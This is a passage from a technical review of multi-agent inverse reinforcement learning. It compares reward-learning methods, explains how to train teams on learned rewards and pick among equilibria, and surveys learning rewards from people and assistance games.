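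MAMQL's results in Gems also depend on the version of the game. MAMQL reached about 90 per cent of the demonstrators' return in Haynam and colleagues' version, which used a grid, 45 moves and demonstrators who collected purple gems and picked up private ones on the way. It reached about 72 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' version, which had free movement, up to 80 steps and mixed demonstrations. The amount of data differed too, but it is hard to say by how much, because Haynam and colleagues give the size of their Gems data as 20,000 episodes in one place but measure their datasets in single steps elsewhere.

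The two groups also scored the learned rewards differently. Haynam and colleagues measured the squared difference from the true reward, which penalises even a harmless constant offset. Zhang and colleagues used correlations, which ignore constant offsets but can still be low for a reward that differs from the true one only by shaping. MAMQL's correlation of −0.14 therefore does not prove that its reward would train a bad team, although its low return in Simple Spread suggests that the reward was fitted poorly there.

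MA-AIRL's score can depend heavily on the set-up. In Yu and colleagues' speaker and listener task, it scored −12.7, the same as the demonstrators, while random policies scored about −126. When Bui and colleagues ran a similar task for MIFQ, MA-AIRL scored −125.5, although their demonstrators reached −19.4. Yu and colleagues had started training from cloned policies, which may explain part of the gap. In each of these comparisons, the new method did best overall, and the researchers knew their own method better than the others. A trial on the actual task is therefore better evidence for a designer than any of the published rankings.

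### Mice that lead and follow

Zhang and colleagues also applied MA-UITD to teams whose reward functions are unknown, using recordings of pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone of an arena to get a reward. With practice, one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. No simulator of mouse behaviour is accurate enough for training MA-AIRL or MAMQL, so a method that needs only recordings has a clear advantage.

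An animal's reward could depend on almost anything, and a flexible network would find many rewards that fit the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the reward to the sum of three components, one each for the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leader's learned reward depended mainly on its own position, while the follower's depended more on being close to its partner. Across five pairs, followers valued closeness significantly more than leaders did ($P=0.026$, tested at one short distance).

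Five pairs are a small sample, and the restricted features also limit how far the result can be interpreted. The mice were rewarded for being in the same zone together. A sum of separate terms for position and distance cannot express this exactly, because the value of a position depends on where the partner is. The model has to approximate it, and closeness to the leader is a good approximation for a follower. The follower may stay close because it enjoys company, or because it has learned that doing so gets it fed. Villin and Dimitrakakis make the related point that rewards learned by maximum entropy and inverse Q-learning methods can reproduce behaviour without being interpretable or socially consistent. They vary partners to measure altruism, and recording the same mice with different partners might help distinguish the two explanations.

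### Choosing a method

The choice depends most on whether a simulator is available. MA-UITD is the only one of the four methods tested on recordings alone, without a simulator. With a simulator, the kind of actions and the purpose of the reward also matter. MIFQ has the best results with large teams, but a designer who wants to train new agents on its implied reward would first have to check that the reward works. If an expert can play alongside the learner, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) offers another option, in which the learner knows its own reward and infers the expert's while both act in the same game.

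| Method | Simulator | Actions | Learned reward | Main reason to choose it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | Needed | Discrete or continuous | One per agent, for its state and own action | Continuous control with a fast simulator | Unstable training; may learn only one of several kinds of play |
| MIFQ | Needed | Discrete; an earlier version describes a continuous variant | One per agent, or an implied team reward | Large teams with a shared reward and limited observations | Nobody has tested its reward |
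| MAMQL | Needed in the version tested | Discrete | One per agent, for joint actions | Mixed motives and a limited budget for simulation | Behaviour fixes only averages of the reward |
| MA-UITD | Not needed | Discrete or continuous | One per agent, for the state reached | Fixed recordings of people or animals | Unreliable in states that the recordings don't cover |

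## Training the team on the learned reward

A designer can use a learned reward to score behaviour, but still has to run reinforcement learning on it to get a working team. The outcome depends on when the training happens, the algorithm and the initial policies. Even agents trained on an exactly correct reward can play differently from the demonstrators and perform worse.

### When to train the policies

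Methods such as MA-AIRL alternate between adjusting the reward and improving the policies, so the team is already trained when the fitting ends. Alternating also corrects some errors in the reward. Suppose the demonstrators often stood at the pot with a dish while a soup finished, and the learned reward gives a cook 2 points for each such step and 10 points for serving. In 60 steps, a cook who waits 10 steps for each of two soups and serves both earns 60 points, while a cook who never leaves the pot earns 120. As the policies improve, the simulated cooks start to wait at the pot far more than the demonstrators did in the recordings, and the fitting step then lowers the points for waiting.

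A designer can instead freeze the reward once it fits and train new policies from scratch, possibly in a different environment. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for single agents. It recovers rewards in one environment, then computes new policies for a target environment whose transition probabilities the designer supplies. Freezing lets the designer reuse a reward when the kitchen changes, but nothing corrects the reward if the new cooks start to loiter. The risk is greater with a method like *MA-UITD*, which fits its reward without running a policy in a simulator.

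A third arrangement starts from cloned policies and improves them on the reward. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Policy Gradients with Sub-optimal Demonstration* (Peng, Xing and Pang, 2019) applies a version of this to combat games. It uses a specified reward, victory or defeat at the end, but the same procedure could use a learned reward. The method first estimates the team's Q-values from the demonstrators' play. To find a good joint action, it starts from the one the demonstrators would take, and the agents take turns switching to their best reply until none gains by switching. For ten agents with ten actions each, one round compares 100 options instead of ten billion joint actions. The method then updates the Q-values as the policies improve, so the team can surpass its demonstrators.

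Cloning provides a policy but no value function, the estimate of how much reward the policy will earn, which many algorithms need to judge which actions are better than expected. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* when they moved trained policies to a new reward. They first trained only the value function while keeping the policy fixed, which made the later training much more stable.

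### Alternation in a driving planner

*Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) uses alternation for cars that have to merge, change lanes and make room for each other. Its planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. Finding a good action for one state is usually much easier than learning a policy for every state, so the planner can adapt quickly when the reward changes.

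The reward depends on seven features of a car's driving: whether the car is in its desired lane, near its desired speed and near the centre of the lane; how hard it accelerates; and whether it crashes, leaves the road or attempts something physically impossible. All cars have the same reward weights, but each has its own desired lane and speed. The linear version of the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The nonlinear version is a small neural network that also receives three of the features from the previous time step.

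For each of six traffic scenarios, the planner generated 50 expert trajectories of 10.4 seconds. The training loop then ran as follows.

1. Choose random reward weights $\theta$.
2. Run the planner on the current reward, picking each action with probability proportional to $e^{cQ}$, where $c$ sets how strongly it favours better actions. Record each trajectory $\tau$ and its probability $\rho(\tau)$.
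3. Compare the $N$ expert trajectories $\xi_j$ with the $M$ sampled trajectories $\tau_k$ by computing the gradient

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla G(\xi_j)-\sum_{k=1}^{M}w_k\,\nabla G(\tau_k),\qquad w_k\propto\frac{e^{G(\tau_k)}}{\rho(\tau_k)}$$

4. Move the weights a small step along the gradient and return to step 2.

Here $G$ is a trajectory's total reward under the current $\theta$, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta$, and the factors $w_k$ add up to one. The formula is the maximum entropy gradient of Ziebart and colleagues, with sampled trajectories in place of all possible ones. Dividing by $\rho(\tau)$ corrects for uneven sampling. If the planner produces one of two equally rewarding trajectories three times as often as the other, each sample of the more frequent one counts a third as much. This approach, called guided cost learning, comes from single-agent work.

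After 2,000 steps, Kurzer and colleagues compared both learned rewards with one they had tuned by hand over many days. The table shows average differences from the hand-tuned reward across the six scenarios.

| Difference from the hand-tuned reward | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with a collision | +1 percentage point | 0 |
| Trajectories reaching the desired lane | −6 points | −4 points |
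| Trajectories reaching the desired speed | +47 points | +45 points |
| Distance from the expert trajectories | −0.39 m | −1.06 m |

Although the averages don't show it, the linear reward did worse than the hand-tuned one in the scenario where a car changes lanes so that another can merge. It raised the collision rate by 5 percentage points and took the cars 1.54 metres further from the expert trajectories. The nonlinear reward brought the cars closer to the experts in all six scenarios. The distance stopped falling at 1.30 metres for the nonlinear reward and 1.98 for the linear one, and Kurzer and colleagues suggest that a larger model might help. The same planner produced the expert trajectories, so the results don't show how well the method would learn from human drivers.

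The fitting step treats each car as a single agent and the other cars as part of its environment. This makes it easier to use the reward with a different number of cars. But every update to the weights changes how all the cars drive, which changes each car's environment. Kurzer and colleagues warned that this could destabilise training, although it did not in their experiments.

### Training together and acting separately

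Most teams need policies that they can use without planning anew at every step. If each agent learns independently, its environment keeps changing as its teammates learn. A central controller avoids this, but the number of joint actions it must choose among grows exponentially with the number of agents, and in practice the agents may be unable to share what they see. Centralised training with decentralised execution is a compromise in which the algorithm uses the simulator's full state during training, and each agent then acts on its own observations.

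QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, does this by value factorisation. Each agent has its own Q-function, and a mixing network combines their outputs into a value for the team, subject to

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q^i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

MIFQ's mixing networks satisfy the same constraint. The constraint ensures that if each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value, the resulting joint action has the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. QMIX trains all the networks together to bring $Q_{\text{tot}}$ close to $r+\gamma\max Q_{\text{tot}}(s',\cdot)$, where $r$ can be a learned reward. The designer can discard the mixing network after training.

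Rashid and colleagues compared QMIX with an earlier method that adds up the agents' values. In their test game, one agent first chooses between two situations. In one, the team earns 7 whatever it does. In the other, it earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The closest sum of two separate values puts the joint choice of B at 6.5, so the additive method chose the first situation and earned 7. QMIX learned the correct value and earned 8.

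Because of its constraint, QMIX can't exactly represent a team reward in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at the same moment, as in the Stag Hunt. What it learns then depends on which actions the agents try. If the hunters choose at random, the closest fit the constraint allows still ranks stag above hare, but if each hunter tries stag less than about 15 per cent of the time, the closest fit ranks hare higher.

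Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policies directly. It runs them in the simulator, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can change a policy. In multi-agent PPO, a value function with access to the full state estimates the expected return, but it is used only during training. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that multi-agent PPO matched or beat QMIX on most StarCraft maps. On a hard map with six units against eight, it won 88 per cent of battles, compared with 9 per cent for QMIX. In a small football exercise with three attackers, it succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for QMIX.

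The central value function helps on some tasks but not others. Independent PPO, whose value function uses only its own agent's observations, did about as well on most of the StarCraft maps. *TABX* (2026) reports that the independent version did better in three scenarios of its newer battle simulator. In the card game Hanabi with five players, however, the central version averaged 23.0 points and the independent one 20.8.

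With a learned reward, two practical details matter more than usual: whether the algorithm reuses old experience, and the scale of the reward. QMIX stores and reuses past experience, so if the reward is still changing, the stored rewards become outdated and the designer has to recompute them. PPO mostly learns from fresh experience and largely avoids this problem. Demonstrations don't determine the reward's scale, which doesn't affect the equilibria but can affect training a great deal. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) reports that in tuning experiments with QMIX and a related method, multiplying the reward by 10 gave a larger improvement than any other change tried.

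### One reward for the team or one for each agent

If all agents receive the same reward, each has to work out how much its own actions contributed, which is called credit assignment. If ten agents' contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, the total has ten times the variance of a single contribution, so an agent needs about ten times as many samples to measure the effect of its own actions equally well. QMIX addresses this by learning how each agent's value contributes to the team's value. The value function in multi-agent PPO removes the variance caused by differences between states, but not the variance caused by what teammates happen to do next.

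Separate rewards give each agent a clearer signal, but they can discourage agents from helping each other. Peng and colleagues give the example of a healthy unit that should step forward to draw fire away from injured teammates. A team trained on individual rewards often fails to learn this, because the unit takes the damage while others benefit.

Methods such as MA-AIRL learn one reward per agent, so a designer who wants to use QMIX has to combine them into one. Adding them up is harmless if the agents share a reward and the fit is good, but otherwise it changes the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players defect in equilibrium although both would do better by cooperating. If each player receives the sum of the two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The designer may want this, but the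 new team is then solving a different problem from the one the demonstrators faced. The sum also depends on the scale of each learned reward. If the fitting method assumes that all demonstrators are equally reliable, the more careful ones appear to have larger rewards, and their preferences count for more in the sum.

With *MA-UITD*, whose agents share their reward features, a designer can instead average the agents' weights to get a team reward for QMIX.

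### The right reward and the wrong convention

Suppose the learned reward for the Stag Hunt is exactly right, giving each hunter 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag yields an average reward of $3q$ and hunting hare yields $1-q$, so stag is better only if $q$ is above 1/4. At $q=0.2$, stag yields 0.6 and hare 0.8. If two learners both start by hunting stag with probability 0.2, each shifts towards hare, which makes stag even worse for the other.

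Policy gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of an action in proportion to its advantage. The advantage of hunting stag is $4q-1$, where $q$ is the partner's probability of hunting stag. With a step size of 0.1, two learners who each start with a 0.2 probability of hunting stag move to 0.18, 0.152, 0.113 and 0.058, then reach zero. They then earn 1 each instead of the 3 they would earn by both hunting stag. If they start at 0.3, they always hunt stag after nine steps.

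According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, independent policy gradient learners with a common reward converge to a Nash equilibrium. These learners settled on hunting hare together, which is a Nash equilibrium, so their behavior is consistent with the theorem.

In this Stag Hunt, if the starting probabilities are random and the learners take small, equal steps, only one start in eight leads to hare. Tang and colleagues studied a riskier version, where hunting stag together gives each player 4, hunting hare together gives each 1, and a lone hare hunter gets 3 while the partner loses 10. Stag is then the better choice only if the partner chooses it with probability above 11/12. They proved that the chance of reaching joint stag hunting from a random start is at most 16 per cent, or about 2 per cent if the loss is 100 instead of 10. In their tests, PPO rarely found the stag equilibrium,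 and found it less often as the loss grew.

Unlike the reward, the recorded actions contain information about which equilibrium the demonstrators had settled on. Policies cloned from the noisy hunters with $\lambda=1$ start by choosing stag about 94 per cent of the time. This is well above 1/4, so further training on the reward leads them to joint stag hunting.

Starting from clones also preserves bad conventions. In the earlier onion example, the cooks do best if both pass onions over the counter, but passing is the better choice only if the partner passes with probability above 1/3. Cooks cloned from demonstrators who pass 2 per cent of the time will keep carrying onions, even if they train on the correct reward. About 78 per cent of pairs would learn to pass if they started from random policies. A designer needs the clones if the agents must join people who carry, but may do better without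 them when building a whole new team.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, keep the demonstrations in use throughout training. They add an imitation term to the usual objective, so that each agent maximises

$$\text{expected reward}+\lambda_{\text{im}}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a small set of recorded actions and $\lambda_{\text{im}}$ sets how much imitation counts. In one test, ten simulated drivers learned from the true reward to avoid each other. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and a driver from one kind of group did badly in the other. Twenty recorded actions, two per driver, were enough for new agents to learn the right side. Behavioural cloning on so little data produced poor drivers.

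Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a Stag Hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. Agents that trained only on the true reward never learned to hunt stag together. Agents that also trained on a moderate number of recorded actions from stag hunters often did. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that a permanent imitation term could create new equilibria, so they suggest fading it out. A fixed term caused no visible problems in their tests, however. A designer with a learned reward already has demonstrations, so this method requires no extra recordings.

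If the aim is the best equilibrium rather than the demonstrators' own, one option is Tang and colleagues' method, which trains teams on many random variations of the reward and then picks the team that does best on the original. They prove that, in a two-player Stag Hunt with random payoffs and random starts, training on $N$ variations produces a stag-hunting team with probability at least $1-0.6^N$, or 99.4 per cent for ten. The method suits learned rewards made of weighted features, because the designer can vary the weights. But it requires the reward to rank the equilibria correctly, and the noisy hunters' behaviour also fitted a reward that ranked hare above stag.

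In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) changed the learning rule instead, so that each agent accounts for how its actions will influence what the others learn. In their Stag Hunt, this raised the share of starting points that led to joint stag hunting from 27.0 to 42.6 per cent. The correction can shift the final policies slightly away from an equilibrium, so they recommend switching it off once the agents cooperate.

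A shared reward can help too. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proves that more starting points lead to joint stag hunting when agents also value their partner's reward. In Tang and colleagues' game, where hunting stag alone loses 10, a hunter does better by hunting stag only if the partner will do the same with probability above 11/12. Giving both hunters the sum of their rewards lowers that threshold to 3/8.

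### Shaping and the choice of equilibrium

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged and demonstrated that it can change which one the agents learn. In their game, one agent chooses between a safe path worth 9 and a risky path on which both agents then pick an action. The risky path is worth 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the game 100 times.

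| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The agents coordinated on the risky path in 72% of runs |
| Potentials that rise towards matching | The agents coordinated in all runs |
| Potentials that rise towards mismatching | The agents never coordinated and took the safe path |
| A bonus for mismatching, not based on potentials | The agents learned to mismatch |

Devlin and Kudenko explain the effect by proving that, for Q-learning agents, shaping is equivalent to raising the initial Q-values by the potential of each state. Shaping therefore affects what the agents try first, and this early experience can affect which equilibrium they reach. Mismatching is not an equilibrium of the original game, so the misleading potentials could not make it a stable outcome, but the ordinary bonus could. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that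 potential shaping is the only bonus of this kind that preserves the equilibria in every game.

Two learned rewards that differ only by shaping may therefore produce teams that behave differently. A designer could also use this effect. MA-AIRL learns a potential function $h$ alongside its reward, and if the fit is good, $h$ approximates how valuable each state was to the demonstrators. Adding $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ back to the reward during training might guide new agents to the demonstrators' equilibrium. The term preserves the game's equilibria, even in a changed environment, as long as the designer computes it from the states the agents actually visit.

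### Signs that training has gone wrong

Reinforcement learning moves the policies toward high learned rewards, even in states that never occur in the demonstrations, where the learned reward is largely guesswork. A designer can check for this problem by tracking how far the new behaviour is from the demonstrations. Kurzer and colleagues used the average distance to the three nearest expert trajectories. If this distance and the learned reward rise together, the policies may be exploiting an error in the reward, though some extra distance is normal in a changed environment.

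Alternating between reward updates and policy training can become unstable. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a changing reward gives the value function a moving target. The typical sign is that the policies cycle between kinds of behaviour instead of settling. Slower reward updates may help. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* uses two loops, taking several steps to fit the expert's reward for each step that changes the learner's own behaviour, and proves that its algorithm converges. Scores under different versions of a reward are not comparable, so the designer should also keep one version fixed and score all policies on it.

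The clearest sign that training has gone wrong is that the learned reward rises while the team gets worse at the task. For example, the loitering cook doubles its learned reward but serves no soup. To notice this, a designer needs a separate measure of success, such as the number of soups served or collisions avoided. The designer can use this measure to decide when to stop training, even if it is too crude to train on.

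A team that has settled on the wrong convention may show none of these signs. Its training is stable, its behaviour may stay close to familiar states, and its reward levels off. Scoring the demonstrations on the learned reward helps find the cause. If the demonstrators score 3 per game and the new team scores 1, training failed to find behaviour that the reward favours, and a different starting point may fix this. If the new team outscores the demonstrators but does worse at the task, the learned reward is wrong.

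## Learning rewards from people, as observer and as teammate

Most of the demonstrators so far have been programs whose true rewards the researchers knew. When the demonstrators are people, the designer also chooses whether the learner watches them from outside or works with the person whose reward it is learning. An observer has to take the recordings as they are, but a teammate's actions change what the person does next, and the person may behave differently in order to teach it.

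### Observing altruism in a kitchen

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an observer can learn how much a group of people values helping others. They divided an Overcooked kitchen into halves with one chef in each. The chefs had separate scores and earned 10 points for every soup they delivered in a 60-second round. The chef on the left had onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right had to walk much further for them. The left chef could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the halves, but this took time away from cooking.

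Each participant unknowingly played three rounds with a bot. In Rounds 1 and 3 the participant had the easier side, and a call for help appeared whenever the bot passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2 they swapped sides, and the bot shared its onions with half of the participants and never shared them with the other half.

The participants were 300 US residents, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14 ($P<0.001$). The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations and the groups overlapped considerably. The effect size of 0.28 reported in the paper compares Rounds 1 and 3, not the two groups. The groups differed statistically significantly only in Round 1. In Round 3, participants shared significantly more than in Round 1 if the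 bot had helped them in between, and about the same if it had not.

Gender may explain part of the difference between the learned rewards. Men shared more than women in Round 1, and 48 per cent of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22 per cent of the White participants. Oliveira and colleagues still found a significant difference between the groups after controlling for gender, age and political orientation, but they fitted each group's reward to all of that group's recordings, men's and women's together.

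They used only Round 1 for the fit. They cut the play into short recordings that start when a participant picks up an onion and end when the participant puts it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 recordings, 476 ended at the bridge. A small neural network computed the reward from 18 numbers, such as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef was holding an onion. The method is a single-agent version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that treats the bot as part of the environment.

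Under the reward learned from Latino participants, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 times as much as having onions in one's own pot. Under the reward learned from White participants, it was worth 0.08 times as much. Oliveira and colleagues also took the ratio of the average reward along a path that ends with sharing to the average along a path that ends with cooking. This ratio was higher for the Latino group's reward in the original kitchen and in six rearranged ones, but it does not measure how many onions an agent gives away.

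### From onions to money

The next test used a new task in which an agent with a good salary decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. Both agents have unpredictable expenses. Oliveira and colleagues transferred two reward values from the kitchen task by hand, using the value of "the other agent has an onion" for "the other agent has money" and the value of "onions in my pot" for "I have money". They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. After training, the agent with the Latino group's values donated more often than the agent with the White group's values.

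This result follows almost directly from the set-up. The two agents differ only in the weight they give to the other player having money, which is 0.27 for the first and 0.08 for the second. Raising the weight on a feature can never make the best policy collect less of that feature, so the first agent had to keep the other player supplied with money at least as well as the second did. The test shows that a learned reward can carry over to a different task once someone has matched the features. It provides no evidence that the participants would have donated in the same pattern, because no people played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running the game with people, and say that a mismatch would mean the agent was culturally misaligned.

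With two groups and one game, the study shows that the method can detect a difference in average behaviour and express it as a readable number, but not that culture caused the difference or that 0.27 measures a value people hold outside the game. Participants received a flat payment, so sharing reduced their points but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues point to research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local gift-giving tradition. If the framing of a game changes how people play, a reward learned in one game may not apply even to the same people in another.

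The recordings also don't show why people shared. Some may have cared about the other chef's score, and others may have wanted the calls for help to stop. Villin and Dimitrakakis use variation in partners to separate altruism from an agent's own reward, but everyone in Round 1 had the same kind of partner. The senior author, Rajesh Rao, expects the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture, according to a University of Washington announcement. More recordings of the same situation would make the averages more precise but would not reveal people's reasons.

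### Working with the person who knows the reward

An observer that has learned a reward still needs to know what to do with it. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that the person values coffee, but the designer doesn't want a robot that wants coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the person and the robot in one Markov game with a shared reward

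$$R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions and $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both receive the reward that the true $\theta$ determines, so the robot gains by finding out what the human wants and the human gains by making it clear. Later work usually calls this an assistance game.

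In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, the learner is a member of the team and the only one who doesn't know the reward. This differs from inferring a cooperating team's reward from outside, as in the traffic-routing work of Natarajan and colleagues, where all the demonstrators know their common reward and the learner only watches.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to solving a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state, and that the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for $\theta$. This makes the problem much easier than the general case of two agents with different private information, but it is still intractable for most realistic tasks.

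### Why expert play is a poor way to teach

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is trying to do the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that a person who wants the robot to do well should sometimes act differently. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

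Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert would make two staples. A robot that assumes expert play learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
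| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and the pair gains about 4. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each when $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert would do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on a grid. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steered a robot while it learned a reward by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each tied to a location, and the researchers drew 500 random sets of weights. An expert demonstrator maximised the reward along its own path. An instructive one chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

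$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the amount of each feature along the path, $\phi_\theta$ is the amount the robot would expect from someone with reward weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the weight given to teaching. In the paper's example, the expert went straight to the best location and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstrator visited both good locations. Across the 500 rewards, robots with an instructive demonstrator learned more accurate rewards and lost less reward when acting alone ($p<0.0001$ on all three measures).

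The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which real people don't. The robot lost the least reward when it expected the human to be moderately reliable. It learned nothing from the path if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards would have led to the same path.

### When the robot expects teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot that assumes expert play can become impossible to correct. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each has one more to place, the person first. One design needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first design, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. If the person places a block at the side, the robot reasons that an expert would always do this for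 the first design and half the time for the second, so it raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13$$

The robot still considers the second design more likely and puts its block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been sure of the second design, so nothing the person does can prevent the wrong result.

One round of reasoning about teaching solves this. A person who wants the second design and knows how the robot thinks would put the block on top, because this makes the design unmistakable without reducing the reward. A robot that expects this can take a block at the side as a clear sign of the first design. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round is enough to get an optimal result whenever the person can signal each goal without losing any reward.

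Their evidence consists of proofs and a simulation. In practice, this robot could infer the wrong design from a person who isn't trying to teach it. If someone wants the second design and places the first block at the side, which is an equally good way to build it, the robot would build the first design. The robot that assumes expert play would have built the right one. Which robot is better depends on how people behave, so a designer would have to test both with users.

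The two can also learn a code by trial and error over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human's goal changes every round. The assistant sees the human's action, responds and then sees the reward. Even with only 10 possible goals and five actions per player, there are about 30 billion pairs of deterministic policies. The paper gives fast algorithms for both players, with an average reward that approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would earn. It also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case figure, and particular games may be much easier.

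### Acting to learn more

A teammate can also choose its actions to learn more about the reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that commits to a policy at the start of each episode. Its partner knows the shared reward, sees the policy and responds to it. The learner's policy is part of the partner's environment, so each new policy lets the learner observe the partner in what amounts to a new environment.

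In the Maze-Maker game, the learner and its partner move a cart around a seven-by-seven grid of rooms with locked doors. At each step the learner unlocks two doors and the partner chooses a direction. Three rooms contain rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and only the partner knows which room holds which reward. If the learner opens a route to just one corner, it can infer little about the others from the partner's path. If it opens routes to two equally distant corners, the partner's choice shows which one is better.

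With more control, a learner could also find out how much more its partner values room A than room B. Suppose it offers a choice between a certain trip to room B and a gamble that leads to room A half the time and to a worthless room otherwise. If the partner takes the certain trip, B is worth at least half as much as A, and other odds would narrow the range further. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the reward depends only on the state and the learner's policies can produce any transition probabilities, the partner's optimal response to at least one of those policies determines the reward up to scale and an added constant. The learner would need to know the reward to find this policy, but it can use the result to check a guess in a single episode.

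Their practical algorithm picks a reward that fits all the responses so far, plays the best policy for that reward, and adds the new response to the evidence. In tests with simulated partners, it soon lost much less reward than a learner that saw responses only to its first, random policy. When the partners were noisy, more recordings from the same environment helped, but recordings from new environments helped considerably more. An observer may likewise learn more from a few recordings in a rearranged kitchen than from many in the original.

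A learner that assumes a shared reward can do badly if its partner wants something else. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* includes a simulated navigation task in which a robot and a human have different rewards. The robot earned −54.2 with Kleine Büning and colleagues' cooperative method and −21.1 with the new method, which infers the human's reward separately from the robot's own. A team that knew both rewards earned −20.2. In a StarCraft battle with a shared reward, the two methods did equally well.

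### Assistance at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only on small grids with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Every correct change to a block adds 1 point to the reward they share, and every incorrect change subtracts 1.

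Ordinary PPO failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with extra help in training, it built only 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to plan. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house.

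Training the assistant requires a model of the person it will help. A model cloned from recordings of five people predicted human actions well but built too slowly, while models trained only on the reward built too fast and predicted badly. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best assistants by training them with a human model that combined cloning and planning. They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that imitated a human helper.

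| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

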